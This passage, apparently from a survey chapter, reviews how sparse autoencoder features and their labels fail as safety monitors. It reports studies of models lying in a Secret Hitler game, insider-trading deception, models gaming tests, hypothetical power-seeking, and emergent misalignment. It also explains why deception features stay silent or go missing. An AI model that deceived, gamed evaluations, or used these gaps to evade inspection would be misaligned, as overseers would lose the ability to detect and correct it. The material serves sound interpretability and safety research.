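In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages that activated a given SAE feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about one in sixteen) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, which means they missed at least half of the new passages. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature is active in place of a general one.

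The researchers checked whether the new passages were at fault by having annotators read 62 that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with other passages, without knowing which were which. The annotators rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature, so the failed passages were nearly as good.

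Two filters in the study's design probably make the features look more useful for a safety inspection than they are. The researchers started with 10,000 features but tested only 2,061, after dropping those too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened. This was reasonable, because otherwise they could not have distinguished an insensitive feature from a badly cut passage. But a feature for something unusual, like a plan to avoid oversight, could easily be among the rare ones they dropped.

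The new passages also imitate the old ones. If a "lying" feature has examples taken from crime novels, GPT-4.1-mini will write more scenes from crime novels, and the feature could have a sensitivity of 100% while failing to activate on a lie in a business email. The test measures how reliably a feature activates on text similar to its examples, but an inspector usually needs to know how reliably it activates across the whole concept. When Tian and colleagues added the feature's label to the instructions, the new passages became less likely to activate it. After looking at samples, they think the labels were sometimes too general, which would mean the labels covered more than their features did.

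### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size, which made the models useless at predicting text. They then trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and used a large Llama model to write the labels and complete the fuzzing test.

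For the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped. The scores did fall almost to chance in a control version, where the researchers replaced the input for each token with fresh random noise, so that even the same word had a different input each time it appeared. In small models, the scrambled versions scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer model.

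A scrambled model can produce features with good labels because it still handles the same word consistently. Suppose an SAE finds a feature in such a model that is active only on "Tuesday". The label "the word Tuesday" predicts its activity perfectly, but the model has learned nothing about weeks. Heap and colleagues found that features from scrambled models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of scrambled models.

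So the trained models had learned something, and their SAEs reflected it, but the interpretability score did not. Korznikov and colleagues had found that partly random SAEs score nearly as well as ordinary ones on a trained model, whereas here the SAEs were ordinary and the model was random. In both cases, a high score shows that a label fits a feature's activity, but the feature may still only detect a single word.

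### A stress test on Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for failures of this kind in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Its public SAEs have about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers, with labels by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers began with a feature that works, "Mentions of coffee and related terms" in layer 18. It is active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the closer a text comes to coffee. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

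Other features do not fit their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". A feature for Morocco is active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", is not active on the word "coffee" by itself, but is active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". A feature labelled as being about climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens, so it has almost perfect sensitivity to climate change but almost no precision.

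Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each feature, Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms that fit its label better than the other four labels, then compared how active all five features were on every list. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. An inspector who chose a "deception in business" feature over a "deception in relationships" feature might be relying on a distinction that exists only in the labels.

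Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and give no failure rate. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method where safety is at stake. That is a fair reply to anyone who trusts labels without checking them, but it leaves open whether 1% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

### Text about lying and a model that lies

Even an accurate label usually describes the text a model reads, whereas a safety question is about what the model does. A language model needs some way of representing lies in order to follow a detective story, and a feature it uses for this could stay inactive when the model itself lies.

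Ronge and colleagues borrow a stricter standard from Freiesleben, who uses addition as an example. Part of a network represents addition if it is active each time the network adds and removing it stops the network from solving sums it could solve before. By this standard, a feature represents lying only if it is active whenever the model lies and removing it stops the lying.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested both parts. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties. The model receives a transcript of five rounds it never played and the start of a sixth. It is secretly the leader of the Fascists and wins if the others elect it president. Two players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

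They then looked at Google's public SAE features for Gemma 2 during such lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

For the second part, they used a version of the game with snails and slugs and steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features picked for labels about deception, identity, scheming and similar subjects. The model kept claiming to be a snail, even when they turned the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" all the way down or all the way up. The same tool worked well on topics. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

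There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Turning up a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, an effect its label did not suggest.

This work is preliminary. The researchers had between 2 and 30 trials per model, and they do not report how often each feature was active during lies compared with honest answers in the same game. The prompt also told the model to play "ruthlessly to win". Still, it is surprising that the features did not activate, because the transcript is full of secret roles and accusations. A feature that detects text about deception might be expected to respond to these, whether or not the model's own answer counts as a lie. So part of the problem may be that the features have low sensitivity, or that their labels were wrong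 from the start.

A second experiment in the same paper looks more encouraging but is hard to interpret. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared SAE activity when it made the trade with activity when it refused. The two groups formed visibly different clusters, without anyone having to choose features by label. But the features that differed most were for things like securities regulation, financial transactions and quantity fields in structured data. They may separate responses that carry out a trade from responses that don't, which is different from detecting whether the model lies about a trade.

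### Why it is hard to find a trustworthy lie

To measure how sensitive a feature is to lying, researchers need a set of cases in which the model is definitely lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such a set. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and describe three ways an apparent example can turn out not to be one.

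A model that misleads someone may be doing so by reflex. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it will mislead Alice, but probably without aiming to affect what she believes. A stick insect misleads birds in a similar way. To test whether a model has such an aim, researchers would have to vary what it thinks its audience knows and see whether its behaviour changes.

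A model's false answer may be role play. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer that began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. The insider-trading scenario has the same problem, because the model is playing a trading bot called Alpha.

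The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think this is better described as a new belief than as a lie. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, the model almost always returned to its usual identity when told it could stop role-playing.

It is unclear whether Secret Agenda involves real deception. The person who wrote the prompt assigned the secret role, and the other players are only lines in a transcript, so the model has nobody to fool. But Smith and colleagues count a bluff in poker as real deception, because the player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the game includes the question of whether the others will "buy it". That reasoning could itself be part of the role play, and DeLeeuw and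 colleagues did not examine Gemini's features.

Nobody knows how to fill in the above table's column for texts that contain a lie when the lies are the model's own. Researchers could count only cases in which the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, but they would then count every unstated deception as honest, and those are the cases for which people most want to look inside the model. Researchers could instead count any statement the model believes to be false. This definition is broader and examples are easier to produce, but researchers would still have to work out what the model believes and whether fiction counts.

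Smith and colleagues also question whether a single feature for deception has to exist. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having a component for them. A general search for good moves can produce each one. A model's lies might likewise come from whatever computation suits the situation. If so, a feature could be accurately labelled "deception" and still miss most of the model's deceptions.

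### How much steering can establish

Steering is the best reply to these doubts, because it tests how a feature affects what the model does. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for security vulnerabilities, the model wrote code with a security bug. Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which amplifying "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered a model's score on a test of social bias. Even in *The Secret Agenda*, amplifying a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

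But the same feature could not be used to stop the lying. Amplifying a feature can produce a behaviour that the model usually produces by other means, so an inspector who monitored this feature for signs of lying might see nothing even when the model lied.

Most of the clear successes also concern topics. If a model writes more about coffee when someone amplifies a coffee feature, it is using the concept in its writing, which is good evidence for the label. The contrast between bananas and lies suggests that a feature for a kind of conduct may not work the same way.

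The result of steering can also depend on its strength. Ronge and colleagues amplified the only tennis feature in layer 16 of Llama and gave the model the prompt "My favorite sport is". Without steering, the model wrote about baseball. At a strength of 1 it wrote about soccer, and at 2 about tennis. Someone who stopped at 1 would have rejected a label that was probably right. But someone who keeps changing the strength until the expected word appears can find support for a label that fails at most settings.

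Steering is useful for correcting labels. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the layer 29 "coffee" feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". This is strong evidence that the feature concerns the letters rather than the drink.

Huang and colleagues ran a related test on neurons. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of certain neurons with their values on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, the swap worked about as well with neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations as with random neurons. It worked far better with neurons chosen for being active on the relevant words and silent on others. The model was therefore using these concepts, but the researchers had picked the wrong neurons when they relied on the explanations.

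Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety work should focus less on what features represent and more on whether people can predict and control what a model writes. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without fully understanding how it works. The comparison is weaker for a model that may recognise tests, because the model could behave well just to pass them, which a drug can't do. Inspectors of such a model still need some way to know what its internal activity means.

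### Patterns that people have no word for

So far, this section has covered labels for concepts that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a model will have some concepts that people lack. They expect even seemingly shared concepts to differ in the details. One example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity matched the sentiment of sentences reasonably well. They prefer to write its concept as "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

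They also propose teaching models new words. In a demonstration, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another stood for the model's own idea of a good answer.

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack". They call this a machine-only synonym, a word that has a real connection to the concept inside the model but makes little sense to people. If a feature were labelled "lack", hardly anyone would guess that it had to do with short answers.

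Hewitt and colleagues partly accept that people can describe anything with existing words if they use enough of them, but argue that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, as if one had to explain what a house is every time one mentioned a house. Feature labels leave even less room for description, because they are only a few words long and someone going through thousands of them looks at each for a few seconds. A language model that has to write a label will also nearly always write something, so a pattern with no name is likely to get the nearest ordinary phrase.

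A feature's number already works as a name for something unfamiliar, and using it avoids the false impression that people know what the feature means. But neither the number nor an invented name helps an inspector decide whether the feature bears on a safety question, which still requires someone to learn the concept.

The best evidence that people can learn new concepts from a model comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without human supervision. They looked for directions in its internal activity that represented new chess concepts. The 2025 version of the paper compares this search to finding a needle in a haystack. They kept only the concepts they could teach, and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom has won a world championship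 title. Hewitt and colleagues take the success of this teaching to show that the concepts were alien but learnable.

This may be hard to repeat in other models. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. They interpret this as a drift toward alien representations, although the deeper layers could still contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

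Chess also has advantages that a safety inspection lacks. AlphaZero wins its games, so there was good reason to think its unfamiliar concepts were worth learning, and a grandmaster who has understood one should choose better moves. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a language model has no such reason to study it over the thousands of others, and no score for checking whether anyone has understood it.

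## Why some concepts have no feature of their own

An inspector who could list every feature in a model and check each one for links to dangerous abilities or intentions would not have to decide where to look. If no feature had such links, the inspector could rule the danger out, instead of only reporting that a search had found nothing. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay critical of the field, calls this hope "enumerative safety", a phrase it credits to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

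Existing dictionaries lack features for many concepts that the model clearly has. A larger dictionary would fill only some of these gaps, which have several causes.

### What a complete list would have to do

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to the hope of being able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. With a complete list of features, researchers could make statements about everything the model computes, which might cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, added that the method would have to work on very large models, and called the idea "vague, highly speculative".

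Even a complete list might not be enough. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* compares features to atoms, because knowing how dangerous each atom is isn't enough to predict how dangerous a molecule will be. Its main example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. None of these features is alarming, and a model would be less useful without them. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of an online textbook, makes the same objection, that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features.

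The essay also quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who argues that a model that would seize power if it could doesn't need to think about doing so before it gets the chance. Similarly, a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. An inspector could therefore have the right feature on the list and never see it active.

These objections apply more to reading a list of labels one by one than to having a complete list, because a dangerous combination is still made of features, and someone who had all of them could study how they work together. That would be an enormous job, since 300 features active on a token form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. But *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that people already formally verify some large programs, including versions of the Linux kernel. They have the program's full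 source code, though, while someone inspecting a language model has an incomplete dictionary of features.

### Counting London boroughs

Researchers can measure how many concepts in a family lack their own feature if they have a complete list of those concepts from another source. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each feature, and a human rater judged whether any label specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, but one about mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely would.

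The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Some of the missing 40% may be in the dictionary after all. If a borough's feature ranked sixth on the prompt, or had a vague label, the study would have counted the borough as missing. It seems unlikely that this explains the whole gap, because the results also followed a clear pattern. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each appeared in text like the SAE's training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and elements that it rarely mentioned usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having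 a feature when its frequency was slightly below this value:

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features, about 12 million for the largest dictionary. One in 12 million is about 83 in a billion, so a concept that appears about 83 times in a billion tokens has roughly an even chance of having its own feature. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features to have the same chance. If only about 35% of the features were live, as in the largest dictionary, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion features in total.

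The computing power needed to find features grows faster than the number of features. Templeton and colleagues say the computing power used in training is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, and they expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of features. With 83 times as many features and 83 times as much data, training would take about 7,000 times as much computing power. They expect finding all the features this way would take much more computing power than training the model itself.

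The rule comes from single words with few other meanings, and even those were sometimes ambiguous. A search for the element lead, for example, also finds the verb "lead". Nobody can look up how often a model suspects that its developers have staged a scene, so the rule gives no exact answer for such a concept, but it suggests that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

A dictionary can represent a concept through a combination of features even if no single feature stands for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. A model's plan to hide something might likewise appear as a combination of features for file permissions, waiting and other people's attention. Each of these features would also be active in thousands of harmless texts, and an inspector looking for a label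 like "hidden plan" would not find one.

*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises a related problem with Roger Grosse's proposal for arguing that a model is safe. Developers would identify "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and go back to a weaker model if these were active more than a handful of times in real use. The features must therefore almost never be active in a model that stays in use, but people currently need examples of a feature being active to label it. Stories about villains might supply examples, as long as the model uses the same feature for a villain's plans and its own. If it doesn't, the frequency rule suggests that an SAE trained on ordinary text may not have learned the feature at all.

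### Specific features that replace general ones

An SAE can fail to give even a common concept a reliable feature, so frequency can't explain every gap. In *A Is for Absorption* (2025), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied how this can happen when concepts form a hierarchy. For example, any word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a", so the general concept is present whenever the specific one is.

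The sparsity penalty pushes the SAE to merge the two. Suppose a model represents "starts with a" as the direction (1, 0) and "starts with ab" as (0, 1). For the word "about", the activation is (1, 1). The SAE can describe it with two features, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. Or it can learn a merged feature that points halfway between the two directions and use that alone, at a strength of 1.41. The merged description has a lower sparsity penalty and is just as accurate, provided that the general feature is inactive on "about". If it were active too, the reconstruction would count the "a" twice. A fixed limit on the number of active features has a similar effect, because the merged feature takes up one place instead of two.

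Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example from a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs of different sizes on these lists and measured the sensitivity of several features to inputs that start with different pairs of letters:

| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
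| 512 | Starts with "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | Starts with "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the smaller dictionary, the "a" feature activates as its label suggests. In the larger one, it misses most inputs that start with "ab", "ap" or "as", because more specific features activate on them instead. It still works perfectly on "ah", which has no feature of its own in the table. Reading the texts that activate the "a" feature would not reveal these misses.

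The same thing could happen to a feature for deception. If an SAE learned a specific feature for false expense claims, the general deception feature might not activate on those claims. The specific feature would activate, but its label could easily be "expense reports", so an inspector searching for deception might never open it.

When a dictionary is too small, several concepts may have to share one feature. Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree", which would save a word until they needed to describe a tree in a field. In one of the researchers' dictionaries, which has 4,096 features, a single feature responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and the robots in the *Transformers* franchise. In a dictionary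 of 131,072 features, the electrical transformers and the robots have separate features.

### Different training runs, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and the seed affects which features the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose reported this in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. It can happen because very different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the loss doesn't measure which of them matches the model's own concepts. A feature for some concern may therefore be missing just because of the seed.

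The features also change with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. This is feature splitting, in which a broad feature is replaced by several narrower ones. The larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) conclude in the title of their paper that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If they are right, no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features, and it is hard to say what a complete list would be.

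Peng and colleagues disagree, and think that models do have a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. In their view, larger SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. If so, many features in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one. They tested this on two embedding models with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones.

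They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, depending on the pair of collections. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data, at most 15% matched, and the share was usually close to zero. So SAE features aren't arbitrary, but even in the best case, about 40% of them had no match when the text changed.

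Their theory also predicts that lost general features will return once the dictionary is large enough, and the "a" feature did recover at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per input as the largest. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from limiting active features too strictly, and researchers can change that limit.

This is the best recent evidence that larger dictionaries will help, although the tests used embedding models and don't show how well the theory holds for a chatbot. The theory itself is also much more reassuring about common features than about rare ones. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of atom $i$, with the atoms in order from most to least common. Under certain assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary of $m$ features will recover atom $i$ if:

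$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

Here $M$ is the total number of atoms and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If there are 1,000 of these and each appears in one text in 10,000, the sum is 0.1. Even with $C$ equal to 1, the guarantee would then cover only atoms that appear in at least one text in ten. In simulations the SAEs did much better than this, so the condition is stricter than necessary, but the guarantee doesn't help an inspector who is looking for a rare feature.

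### Concepts that take up more than one direction

The argument so far has assumed that each concept is a single direction that either is or isn't in the dictionary, but some concepts may have more structure. For example, the days of the week form a cycle, and a model might represent them as points around a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Researchers call such shapes feature manifolds.

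An SAE can describe a circle only by covering it with separate directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, until there were dozens. Each feature responded to a short arc. Someone inspecting a concept represented as a circle might therefore find many narrow features and none for the whole concept.

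The tiles can also use up room that rarer concepts need. Michaud and colleagues treat the SAE as dividing a fixed number of features among the model's concepts so as to minimise:

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of concept $i$, $n_i$ is the number of features the SAE gives it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that concept. Suppose a circular concept is present on one token in ten, and another tile would lower its loss by 0.0001. The tile would lower the average loss per token by 0.00001. A feature for a concept present on one token in a million would lower the average loss by only 0.000001, even if it cut that concept's loss from 1 to 0. The extra tile reduces the average loss ten times as much, so the SAE adds the tile and leaves the rare concept out.

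In one of their simulations, the most common concept was a manifold whose loss fell slowly, and all the others were simple directions. A simulated SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts, so about 97 million features went to the manifold. In a case like this, the frequency rule would badly overestimate what a larger dictionary could find.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. It depends on how common the concepts are and what shape they have, and nobody has measured either well enough. When the points in their artificial data varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping and the SAEs did not tile the shape. If real manifolds vary in the same way, the problem may be small.

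### The part that the features don't describe

An SAE's reconstruction always leaves something out, up to 35% of the variation in the activations for Claude 3 Sonnet. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark call this remainder "dark matter" in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Michaud and colleagues mention two possible explanations for it. There may be an extraordinary number of very rare features, which larger dictionaries should gradually recover. Or SAEs may make wrong assumptions about how models represent things, in which case a larger SAE of the same kind could keep missing the same things.

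The 35% measures variation, so it doesn't show what share of the model's concepts is missing. A rare concept contributes very little variation. If a concept is present on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variation there, omitting it leaves out 0.00001% of the total. A dictionary could describe 99.9% of the variation and still lack thousands of such concepts.

An inspector may learn more from the reconstruction error on a particular token than from the average error. If the error is much larger than usual when a model decides to delete a file, the features describe that decision poorly, even if their labels seem to explain it. A small error is less informative, because the features can miss a concept that makes up little of the activation but still affects the model's behaviour.

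### Tests in which researchers know the true features

These causes are hard to tell apart in a real model. Artificial data make this easier, because researchers choose the true features themselves. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with 3,200 features, the most common ones appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. The SAEs mostly missed the rare ones, which fits the frequency rule.

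Rarity was only part of the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK found nearly all of them, but an SAE called BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200, while still accounting for about 67% of the variation. The main difference is that TopK limits the number of active features on every sample, while BatchTopK limits the total over a batch of samples. The researchers think the stricter limit makes TopK less likely to learn some other description of the data.

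They also tested whether successful edits show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. In one test, they took feature values from the word "Tokyo" and put them into a sentence about Paris, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.73 on this test, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. An inspector who changes a model's behaviour by editing features therefore can't conclude from this that the SAE divides up the model's concepts correctly.

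Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger test, with 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Unlike Korznikov and colleagues' features, many of these form hierarchies, and some tend to appear together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because dictionaries for real models are also smaller than the number of concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data and includes a "perfect oracle", an imaginary SAE that detects the first 4,096 features without error. Even this SAE has no feature for the other 12,288, three quarters of the total.

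None of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained came close to the oracle. The best was a Matryoshka SAE. During training, it has to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of features, then with larger groups that each include the one before, up to the full dictionary. The smallest group lacks the specific features, so it has to contain general ones that work by themselves. This should make absorption less likely, since a general "a" feature that did not activate on "about" would make the first reconstruction less accurate. On a combined measure of precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect, the Matryoshka SAE reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97.

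The Matryoshka SAE did this despite poor reconstructions. Matching Pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions but was poor at finding the true features. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse. Anyone choosing an SAE by reconstruction score would have picked one of the worst for finding concepts.

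It isn't clear which design an inspector should use instead. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, which had more features for each dimension and no hierarchies, the Matryoshka SAE was one of the three SAEs that did far worse than TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK in their main comparison. The right choice seems to depend on how concepts are arranged in a real model, which people are using the SAE to find out.

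Their benchmark also gives little evidence about very rare concepts. Its rarest features have a base frequency of one in 2,000 samples, whereas under the frequency rule, a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary if it appears about once in 12 million tokens. But every true feature in the benchmark is a single direction, which is what SAEs are meant for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasonably conclude that SAEs have problems that don't come from models representing concepts in unexpected ways.

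They found that when an SAE used more features per sample, its sensitivity rose and its precision fell. An inspector who mainly fears missing a pattern might therefore use more features and accept more false alarms. This has a limit, since Weng and colleagues found no safety features when they allowed 2,000 features per token.

### Larger, repeated and specialised dictionaries

A larger dictionary may help capture rare concepts. In Peng and colleagues' tests with letters, places and species, the two largest SAE sizes were best at recovering both general and specific concepts. But in Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, the share of dead features rose with size, from about 2% to 35% and then 65%, although they expect better training to reduce this. And if manifolds are using up the features, a larger dictionary could mostly divide those manifolds into smaller pieces instead of capturing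 rare concepts.

Another option is to train several SAEs with different seeds and search all of them, which would help when a feature is missing by chance. If each SAE had an independent 50% chance of learning a feature, three would give an 87.5% chance that at least one had it. But for a very rare concept, the chance might be 1% per SAE, and three would raise it only to about 3%. People would also have three times as many features to label, many of them near-duplicates.

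Inspectors can also change the training text. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, they could collect 10 million tokens in which it appears 1,000 times, or once in every 10,000 tokens. If the frequency rule still held, an SAE would then need about 10,000 live features, rather than a billion, to have an even chance of learning the concept. The inspectors could train a new SAE on the collection, continue training a general one on it, or train a small SAE on whatever the general one leaves unexplained. The small SAE wouldn't need features for grammar and other things that the general SAE already covers.

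Unlike SAEs trained on web text, those trained on chat conversations usually have a good feature for refusal, which suggests that the choice of training text can matter a great deal. A specialised SAE is probably the most practical of these remedies for an inspector with a specific worry and a good collection of examples. In one audit of a model with a deliberately planted behaviour, the SAE had no feature for the key concept, and better-chosen training text might have produced one.

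But someone has to name the concern before collecting the text, and the text has to make the model use the concept. An SAE trained on thrillers, which contain plenty of deception, might learn only how the model represents deceitful characters. A model could also have a habit that appears only after a particular phrase. If the SAE's training texts never included that phrase, the SAE would have no examples of the pattern to learn from. To choose the right texts, the inspectors would already have to know or guess the phrase.

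## Methods that search without a list of concerns

An inspector with no specific concern in mind can still compare a model with an earlier version of itself, have another model describe the first model's activations in words, or check whether the model produced an answer in an unusual way. These methods have found patterns that nobody had thought to look for. They still depend on human judgement, but for different choices, such as which earlier version to compare or which tokens' activations to describe.

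### What training changed

Model diffing compares the internal activity of two models. Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranking features by how much their activity had grown during training. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, should leave most features for things like grammar and geography largely unchanged, so the list of features that changed should be far shorter than the full dictionary of features.

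Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this approach at OpenAI to study emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found this effect in GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of wrong advice on a single subject. After fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

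To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and calculated the change in each feature's average strength:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

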